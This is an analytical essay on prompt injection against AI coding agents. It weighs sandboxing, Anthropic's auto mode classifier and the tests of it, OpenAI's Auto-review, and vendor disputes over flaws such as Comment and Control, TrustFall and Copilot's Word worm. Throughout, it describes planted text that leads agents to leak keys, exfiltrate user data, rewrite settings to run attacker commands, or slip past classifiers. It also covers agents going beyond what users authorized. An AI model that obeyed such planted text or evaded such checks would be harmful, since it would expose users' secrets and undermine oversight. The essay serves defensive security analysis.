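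A coding agent often has all three, since it works with private source code, reads other people's documentation and runs commands with an internet connection. Willison thinks the outgoing connection is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent far less useful. He thinks avoiding untrusted text altogether is unrealistic, given how people want to use these tools.

The trifecta only addresses data theft, however. An agent with no outgoing connection could still delete files or write a flaw into code that the developer might then publish. It can also be hard to tell whether one of the three elements is missing. Cline's agent for sorting bug reports didn't have the passwords for publishing releases, but it shared a storage area with the release system. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could steal the passwords through that shared storage.

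David C describes a broader rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's bug report could then do only what the stranger could do, such as post a comment. This would prevent sabotage as well as theft, but the agent could no longer fix the bug in the same session.

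### Why a sandbox earns more trust

Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their outgoing connections, monitoring what they do, and keeping passwords and access keys out of their reach. Willison agrees that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker's attention.

He distrusts defenses that rely on AI because they are "non-deterministic by nature". I don't think randomness is the main problem, since a classifier that always gave the same answer could still misclassify a cleverly worded attack. A sandbox is better in this respect because if it blocks all network connections, it blocks them however convincing the attacker's text is.

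Fixed rules can still have gaps. Claude's chat product had a rule meant to stop the model from visiting a web address that an attacker had told it to construct. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around it by having the model follow a series of links on a prepared website. This revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic also limited its Cowork agent to approved sites, but these included an Anthropic service through which an attacker could receive files.

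So enforced limits bound the damage only if someone has found every route by which data can leave. Finding those routes is still more manageable than anticipating every sentence that might fool a model. Anthropic fixed the flaw Paul found by no longer letting the model follow links from pages it had fetched, which blocks that attack however it is worded.

Willison also prefers a sandbox to a list of approved commands. In March 2026 he discussed an attack on a Snowflake coding agent. The agent treated one type of command as safe even though it could contain a second, harmful command. He would rather assume that an agent's command can do anything the operating system allows, and restrict what the operating system allows.

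### What the official bodies advise

In an essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C fears that if companies build AI into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection, they could face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, by which time databases had become a core part of many websites, few of which had protected themselves. Better defaults made the attack rare only after about a decade of breaches. Prompt injection could turn out worse, since it may never have an equally dependable fix.

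On May 1, 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. That guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would rule out much of what companies use coding agents for, since their source code is usually sensitive.

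The agencies say that strong controls on an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They recommend filters for prompt injection, along with isolation, human approval for some decisions, and threat modeling with the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS catalogs. Until evaluation methods mature, they want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize containment over efficiency.

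This guidance supports the pessimists' recommendations more than their account of the problem. Prompt injection is only one of the many risks it covers, along with excessive permissions, accidents and unclear responsibility. It illustrates these risks with hypothetical scenarios and doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. The official view also isn't entirely independent of the critics' view. David C thanks Rehberger for discussions about the essay, and the British agency that published the essay also helped write the joint guidance.

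### When nothing has gone wrong yet

In December 2025 Willison discussed Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how an organization ignores a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and over time ignoring the rule becomes normal. Rehberger thinks AI companies do this when they let unreliable model outputs trigger important actions. He writes that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

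Shostack (2026), in *Secure By Design roundup*, agreed that people are starting to accept AI defenses that would be shocking in any other context.

The lack of a disaster is some evidence of safety, but very little if hardly any capable attackers have tried to cause one. It would be reassuring if thousands had tried and failed. Treating the lack of a disaster as a sign of danger would be a mistake, because then no outcome could count against the claim that the danger is serious.

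The Challenger comparison works better as an argument about warnings. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's booster seals on earlier flights, and managers came to accept it. The equivalent for coding agents would be the flaws that Rehberger reported and vendors didn't fix. A critic can cite these flaws without assuming anything about why a disaster hasn't happened.

### What would count against this view

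Willison's disaster forecast is one test of this view, and the independent confirmation he asked for would be another.

In something close to an independent test, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none worked. Willison found this surprising and said it matched his own impression that the models had improved, but he added that the result "provides no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

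That reply is correct, but it would be equally correct after 6 million failures. If pessimists accept only a guarantee, no test can ever change their minds. Willison's practical advice is narrower. He objects to deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. By that standard, better test results could justify giving agents more freedom in jobs where mistakes are easy to undo.

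Irarrázaval's test is also limited evidence about coding agents. Attackers could reach the assistant only by email, and its instructions prohibited it from revealing secrets or running commands in response to an email. A coding agent can't follow such a strict rule about everything it reads. The evidence would be stronger if skilled attackers with plenty of time and knowledge of how the defense worked had failed against agents doing ordinary programming.

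Researchers could also test the claim about models directly. Ye and colleagues suggest using their classifiers to check whether a new training method changes how a model represents the source of a text or only teaches it to recognize more attacks. If a model consistently represented web pages as web pages, even when an attacker had imitated the user's style, that would cast doubt on the pessimists' first premise.

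### The price of isolation

The main practical objection to isolation is that it makes agents less useful. gu-log (2026), a blog summary of Anthropic's account of why it built auto mode, explains that developers have to configure a sandbox for every new capability. Any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A coding agent often needs to download packages or read current documentation, so the developer either permits some connections or does that work by hand.

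Allowing a sandboxed agent some outside connections brings back part of the original problem. Crosley cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that sandboxes are only a small part of the solution when agents need outside information to be useful. Something still has to check the traffic that the sandbox lets through, and if an AI model does the checking, an attacker may be able to fool it too.

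Willison's response is to look for more productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode as a step in this direction. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organizations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" features that an attacker could use to get data out of ChatGPT. For example, ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

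Lockdown Mode removes considerable functionality, including agent mode, the research feature and file downloads, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, also states that the setting doesn't stop injections from reaching the model or influencing its answers, and that it can't guarantee that no data will leak. Willison inferred from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief. His inference seems fair, although it doesn't establish how likely such a theft is.

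Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex users can instead list the sites the agent may contact. The settings page labels internet access "Elevated Risk", and OpenAI says it will remove such labels once its defenses have improved enough for general use. For now, developers have to decide how much internet access each task justifies.

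## The case that layered defenses have made the risk small

Anthropic defends auto mode by comparing it with what developers do now. On this view, a check that misses some attacks is still worth having if the people it replaces miss more. Before its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. It reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, had already gone further at a conference in July, where Willison quotes her as saying that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

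Anthropic has since extended the change. According to its current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan.

### How the layers work

Anthropic trains Claude to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads, and this training has become more effective. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

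A separate program, called a probe, scans web pages, files and command output before Claude reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe still passes the text to Claude but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request.

The classifier then checks what Claude tries to do. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the content the agent has read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website. The classifier never receives the file, so the instruction can't influence it. It receives the attempt to send passwords to a stranger's website, which the user didn't request. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude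 Code goes back to asking the user.

An injection therefore has to get past the probe, steer the model, and produce an action that the classifier classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. If each layer independently let through 5% of attacks, one attack in 8,000 would succeed. When Opus 5 came out, Claude Code creator Boris Cherny similarly argued that with all these layers in place, the success rate of injection "drops to ~0", as quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*.

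The layers aren't independent, though. In Willison's example, a package's documentation asks for a malicious setup step, which could get past every layer because it looks like normal programming. Hiding the planted text from the classifier removes one way for the layers to fail together, but it doesn't help when the action itself looks ordinary.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

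The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve prompts without checking them, since most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves around 99% of the requests it receives. That rate doesn't mean the reviewer approves requests without checking them.

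By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

For people who work this way, auto mode adds a check where they had little or none, and it suspends their broadest rules while it runs. But a new default doesn't automatically apply to people who have chosen a different one. They may get a single prompt asking whether to switch, so some of the least protected users could keep their current settings.

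### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that people miss dangerous commands is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

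The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as their attention declined, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

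Developers might check a command that could delete a real customer database more carefully than the testers did, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Developers would also have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for this study. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so it doesn't get its results by blocking most actions.

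The more serious limitation is that the study used clearly dangerous commands. Someone who plants an injection would sensibly pick a command that looks routine. Tired reviewers would probably miss such commands too, so auto mode might still do better than they would. But the 89% figure is weak evidence of how many injections auto mode would stop. Anthropic relies on its separate test of 720 injection attempts for that.

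Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude running for hours, and more actions mean more chances for something to go wrong. But in the study, people let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. An agent would have to attempt about eight times as many of them before the extra activity canceled the benefit, which leaves a wide margin, at least for accidents.

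### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

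Unlike the tester study, this evidence comes from real work, but the comparison is less controlled. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have had different tasks or habits from those who didn't. The model that graded the sessions could also have made mistakes, although these would favor auto mode only if they differed between the groups.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be slightly more common per session under auto mode. Auto mode sessions may also have been longer, in which case a per-session comparison would understate auto mode's advantage per action. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

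### Apollo Research's attacks

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier would block them. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting, which now includes whether code is going to a public or a private repository.

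Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The unseen attacks matter most because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks it was given. If the classifier also missed 12% of the unseen attacks at first, the reported changes imply that it now misses just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over. Anthropic cautions against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

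Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot meant to develop testing methods and doesn't publish its own miss rates. It raises questions that a better classifier alone won't settle, such as what it means for a user to authorize an action during a task that runs for days. Anthropic collaborated with Apollo and implemented its recommendations, so the work falls between an internal test and the independent confirmation that Willison asked for.

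### The 17% miss rate

Critics and researchers often cite a less favorable figure, that auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions. The figure comes from Anthropic's own engineering post on how it built the feature.

Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Either the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier let through about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

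The miss rate is partly the result of Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, which missed 6.6% of these actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower step then reconsiders whatever was flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. This tradeoff makes sense if people who are interrupted too often turn the checks off.

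In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The 17% figure is somewhat out of date, because Anthropic measured it with an older classifier model and before the work with Apollo.

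### What outside researchers found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auto mode judges consent. Its 128 test requests were clear in purpose but often vague about the target, such as a request to cancel "my stale job" on a system where several jobs had similar names. Claude attempted 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

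The classifier did not review 51 of those actions because they were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode permits automatically. It allowed 64 of the 91 it did review, or 70%. It also blocked about a third of the legitimate actions it reviewed. Overall, Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues say their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic also exempts file edits because developers can normally review them through version control, and the test setup widened this gap. When the usual command was missing, Claude edited the file that stood in for the real list of jobs. The test used an older Claude model and contained no injections. Still, it suggests that the classifier often misjudges consent when a request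 is ambiguous, as many real requests are.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026) ran a larger comparison in October on 682 programming tasks, each with a specific harm that an agent could easily cause. In 275 of them, the danger came from an instruction planted in a file or in a tool's output. Across all the tasks, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step.

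The benefit is much smaller than Anthropic reports, but neither the agent nor the classifier was an Anthropic model, and the two runs used different software around the agent. The result therefore applies more to auto mode's general design than to the product people use.

Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Auto mode did poorly, with harm in 62.7% of these tasks, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. They replaced its classifier with their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows an AI reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer objects. With the same models, harm fell to 6.9% of tasks.

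They were testing their own invention on tasks they had written, and none of the attacks was tailored to it. But the comparison suggests that auto mode's classifier failed mainly because it lacked information. Rehberger's August attack, which Willison (2026) discussed in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, exploited a similar gap by putting the harmful code in a file that an ordinary-looking program loaded.

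### OpenAI's version of the argument

OpenAI also argues that too many approval prompts make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues say frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. OpenAI's alternative, Auto-review, has a second AI agent approve or refuse requests in the user's place. With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

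In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

Codex relies on its reviewer less than Claude Code relies on its classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent still runs in a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 93% stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer receives some of the content the agent has read. This gives the reviewer more context but also lets planted text reach it.

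OpenAI's conclusions are more cautious than Cat Wu's. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company says it doesn't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

### Willison's reply

Willison accepts that auto mode improves on manual approval but points out that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

Willison still wants a sandbox by default. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, he noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that it allowed agents to install the packages listed in a project's files. If the project doesn't specify exact versions, an attacker who takes over one of those packages can get code onto the developer's machine without the classifier blocking it. Users of the LiteLLM package had been attacked this way that same morning.

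Anthropic mostly compares auto mode with manual prompts or with no checks, so its evidence doesn't address this objection. To show that auto mode makes a sandbox unnecessary, someone would have to test the same agents on the same tasks with auto mode alone, with a sandbox alone, and with both.

Developers can use Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode together. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default. If a command needs a connection, Claude names the sites, the classifier reviews them, and Claude Code opens only the approved ones for that command. Fixed rules then enforce the list, which is much of what Willison asked for, but an AI model still decides which sites are on it.

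## The case that this is an ordinary permissions problem

Some practitioners think the main problem is what an agent can access, rather than how well its model resists injection. They say an agent that leaks a password had one it didn't need, which security engineers have known how to fix for decades. Vendors make a related argument when they reject a researcher's report, saying that the user gave permission for what happened, so the behavior is outside the product's threat model.

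The two claims are easy to confuse because both deny that injection is the real flaw. The practitioners want developers to fix something else, while a vendor that cites consent may be saying that nothing needs fixing.

### Familiar flaws under a new name

chasepd, a security blogger who calls prompt injection "very overrated", starts from the fact that a language model can only output text. Any damage has to come from ordinary software that acts on the text.

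Two of chasepd's examples are access-control flaws with conventional fixes. In one, a customer talks a car dealership's assistant into selling a car for $1. The model sends that price to the sales system, which accepts it. The system should never have taken a price from the customer's side of the transaction, and a customer could perhaps have sent it the same request without the assistant. In the other example, a chatbot reveals one customer's records to another because its developer gave it access to everyone's.

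Thacker gives the example of an assistant that summarizes email. A planted message might get it to leak the summary through an image link, an outgoing email or a web request. He counts these as three bugs because each needs its own fix: blocking images from unknown sites, asking the user before sending anything, and fetching only addresses the user has supplied. A company that files all three under "prompt injection" may close two of the reports as duplicates and leave those bugs unfixed. Thacker has a stake in the argument, since he says this has cost him and his friends bounty money, but the unfixed bugs would also hurt users.

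chasepd's question about the dealership, whether an attacker could have done the same thing without the model, also shows where the argument weakens. A stranger who files a bug report can't normally run commands on the maintainers' machine. If a coding agent runs them on the stranger's behalf, the agent has created the access.

chasepd concedes roughly this case. The example is Cursor, an AI code editor, connected to a developer's GitHub account and opened on an unfamiliar project whose files contain planted text. chasepd accepts that private code could leak, but adds that the developer must have let the tools run automatically or be clicking "Accept" on everything. Going by Anthropic's figures on permission prompts, that describes a lot of developers. The "overrated" argument therefore applies much better to a customer-service chatbot than to an agent with a command line.

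### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, reported that text on GitHub could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal access keys. Guan published the findings as "Comment and Control".

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid bug bounties. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, give the same three amounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes Google's payment as undisclosed.

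| Company | Bounty | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | First called it a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, later a known architectural limitation |

None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier for a specific software vulnerability. They also didn't answer Lyons's questions, so their reasoning is known publicly only from their dealings with Guan.

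Anthropic raised its severity score for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4, presumably on the 0-to-10 Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), though the press reports don't name the scale. The score describes how bad the flaw would be if someone exploited it, and analysts can disagree about such scores. A bounty may also reflect how much a company wants people to test a particular product, which may explain why the payment was only $100 for a flaw with such a high score.

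Guan's diagnosis largely supports the permissions view. These agents processed strangers' text in the same place where they had powerful tools and secret keys. He recommends treating an agent like a very powerful employee and giving it only the access its job requires. An agent that summarizes bug reports, for instance, doesn't need credentials that let it change the project.

*Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub's automation service can withhold secrets by default when an outsider proposes a change from a separate copy of the project. A maintainer who overrides that default has made an ordinary configuration mistake.

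The companies' fixes didn't follow this diagnosis, though. Google added instructions, a kind of defense that Thacker calls helpful but usually possible to bypass, and left its agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one command instead of granting only the tools a security review needs. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different wording, although he hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix.

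Anthropic's documentation now says the review tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should examine only trusted changes. It advises maintainers to approve outside contributors' work before the tool runs. Maintainers who follow this advice are much safer, but the changes that most need a security review often come from strangers.

### What Microsoft counts as a vulnerability

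Microsoft has published more detailed criteria than most vendors, and they were applied in a dispute in early 2026. The security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to a summary on the blog of TecnetOne, a technology company, Russell had used direct and indirect injection to expose the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), bypassed a restriction on file uploads, and run commands inside Copilot's isolated environment.

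Microsoft closed the cases. HackingPassion, a security blog, quotes the company as saying that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities." According to TecnetOne, Microsoft reasoned that the behavior crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorized data or greater privileges.

Those reasons match Microsoft's published severity classification for AI systems:

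| What an attacker can do | Microsoft's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no action by the user | Critical |
| Do the same, but only after the user clicks something | Important |
| Influence what the model writes | Content issue, assessed separately |
| Extract the system prompt | Not in scope |

Microsoft (2025) accepts that injection can be a vulnerability and that the risk exists whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input. It then grades the consequences. A user who manipulates their own session has attacked nobody else, so the rejection of Russell's reports is fairly easy to defend.

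Other commentators defended Copilot's behavior as an unavoidable limit of language models. Russell replied that Claude refused the same inputs, so Microsoft could have blocked them. That is a good argument that the behavior was avoidable, but it doesn't show that anyone else was at risk, which was Microsoft's test.

Microsoft has since recognized injection flaws that meet the test. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Microsoft assigned a CVE to a flaw in Outlook's Copilot that let hidden instructions in an outsider's email insert internal material into replies to the attacker. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers Copilot flaws found by the security company Varonis, one of which let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Microsoft learned of the flaws in December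 2025 and eventually addressed them.

The label also affects what researchers earn. In a bounty program that ran in February and March 2026, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The maximum for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, was $8,000 at the same severity. Researchers therefore had a financial reason to report a prompt injection as a conventional flaw if they could show that it exploited one.

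Some of the program's exclusions are harder to justify than the rule about other users. Microsoft said it might not pay for types of vulnerability for which it was already investigating broad mitigations, or for flaws it addressed only through documentation. The documentation rule makes a flaw's eligibility depend partly on how Microsoft chooses to respond to it. These rules govern payment, so Microsoft can still fix a flaw that doesn't qualify.

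### Trusting a folder

When a developer first opens a project, a coding agent may ask whether to trust the folder. *TrustFall*, a report by the security company Adversa AI, showed that a hostile project could run its own code through Claude Code once the developer said yes. Three other command-line agents behaved the same way. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model because, in its view, a developer who chooses "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to the project's full configuration.

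The view that prompt injection is an ordinary permissions problem has some merit. Running a stranger's code was dangerous long before AI, and ordinary development tools also execute scripts that come with a project. A vendor can't guarantee the safety of code that a user has decided to run.

Adversa AI leaves it to Anthropic to decide what counts as a vulnerability, but SecurityWeek quoted Adversa as saying that whether users are making an informed decision when they see this dialog "is not a close question. They are not."

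The trust dialogs differ in how much they explain. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Gemini CLI lists by name the helper programs that a project wants to start. Cursor's dialog mentions such programs only in general terms, and Copilot's doesn't mention them. All of the tools preselect the option to trust the project. A developer using Gemini CLI can see which programs would start, so the same keypress is better evidence of consent there than in Copilot.

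Claude Code shows no dialog when it runs on a build server, which tests changes automatically. The maintainers agreed to something when they set up the automation, but they couldn't have known what a stranger would submit months later.

Consent given at the start is also weak evidence that the user accepts later changes to files. Kwon, a developer, argues this in *It's not a bug, it's spec*. By his account, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs for a group of flaws in their tools because changing the relevant settings requires the user's explicit permission. Kwon replies that an agent often gets permission to edit everything in a project when the developer opens it, so "explicit" permission can mean only that the developer started the program. He is promoting his own monitoring tool, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

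AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, accepted a similar objection. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) reported that planted text could make AWS's coding tool, Kiro, change project settings so that they later ran an attacker's commands. The developer's earlier decision to trust the folder didn't prevent this. AWS assigned a CVE with a severity score of 8.8 and changed Kiro so that it asks before editing such files.

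Cursor closed a related report as "Informative", saying that findings that require a malicious program "lack an attack vector". But the researchers had described how planted text could make the agent itself create the program, which would run later.

Kalendarov and colleagues also reported flaws in which a malicious program already sat in the project folder. OpenAI closed the report it received as "Not Applicable" because an attacker who could put the program there would already have access to the machine. The researchers answered that the program could arrive with an ordinary download. GitHub paid a bounty for a comparable flaw but rated it low and did not commit to a fix, although the program ran before any trust prompt appeared. Google eventually recognized the flaw reported to it as valid.

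These flaws weren't identical, so some of the difference in the verdicts may be justified. But AWS and Cursor gave different answers to much the same question, whether an agent under a stranger's influence should be allowed to write something that later executes. AWS's answer seems better, because consent should cover only what a developer could reasonably foresee from the dialog, and few would foresee that an agent might rewrite the settings they had just approved.

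Adversa AI's proposed fix for Claude Code fits the view that this is an ordinary permissions problem. According to SecurityWeek, the company proposed that Claude Code ignore certain powerful settings when they come from inside a project and accept them only from places the project can't control.

### When the permission is the job

Some injections can do harm even when the system has no excessive permissions. Thacker allows for these in the remaining 5% of his estimate. His example is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker could plant text in the logs that makes the system ignore a real threat, which does harm even though the system only reads and reports. People could check every log themselves, but that would defeat the purpose of the system.

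If Anthropic's security review tool had no access to keys, an attacker couldn't use it to steal them, but planted text could still get it to overlook a vulnerability. Likewise, an agent that fixes bugs has to be able to write code, so an attacker who steers it into writing an unsafe fix needs no extra permission. Human review before release is a conventional safeguard against both, but it works only if the reviewer notices the problem.

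A flaw in Microsoft Word shows how hard such cases can be to fix. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports on work by the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy. Hidden text in a document could make Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the hidden text into the finished file, which could then affect the next document. Måløy told Microsoft in March 2026, and the attack still worked in July after two fixes. According to iTnews, Måløy praised Microsoft's cooperation, so neglect doesn't seem to explain the delay.

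Copilot has to read one document and write another to do this job. Microsoft could keep hidden text away from the model, but visible text can carry instructions too. Under a literal reading of Microsoft's severity table, changing a revenue figure is a content issue because it only influences what the model writes, though most companies would probably disagree if the wrong figure reached their investors.

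Thacker's 95% figure is an estimate from experience, not a count. The share may be lower for coding agents, which mainly write code that other people will run.

Miessler thinks the label matters even when the fix is conventional. The damage from SQL injection also depends on what the database account can reach, yet it has its own entry, CWE-89, in the industry's catalog of software weaknesses, and nobody calls it merely a delivery mechanism. He fears that developers who see the model's confusion as unavoidable will stop looking for designs that remove it, such as a way to sign genuine instructions.

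In practice, Miessler and Thacker hold similar positions. Miessler agrees that a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because bounty programs exist to fix specific problems. A team building a new product has more reason to record the model's weakness separately, because the team can still choose a different design.

### What a CVE is for

GitHub's phrase "known architectural limitation" suggests a reasonable argument against issuing a CVE for Comment and Control. A CVE helps administrators identify affected software and find the version that fixes it. If attackers can fool any model, no version is free of the problem, and there would be no end to issuing a CVE for each wording that works. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) argues that AI flaws are harder to report and fix because they often exploit probabilistic systems and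 fall outside traditional threat models.

mbgsec's blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) makes the strongest version of this argument. It argues that blocking one prompt achieves little because researchers soon find another, often the same day. It compares injections to malware. Nobody privately reports each new virus to Microsoft as a Windows vulnerability, but defenders share news of it as quickly as possible. On this view, a flaw that nobody can patch should be made public because users need to know what risk they are taking.

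The argument against CVEs applies to the general weakness of models, but less well to the products in Comment and Control. Anthropic changed its review tool after Guan's report, so users had a reason to update. Guan told Lyons he knew that some users were still tied to a vulnerable version and might never find out that it was vulnerable. The Next Web notes that vulnerability scanners won't flag a problem that has no CVE.

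The practitioners' version of the permissions view also leads to the opposite conclusion from GitHub's. If the real flaw is that a particular agent has access it doesn't need, then the flaw is in that product and its maker can patch it, which makes it the kind of flaw CVEs are meant to cover.

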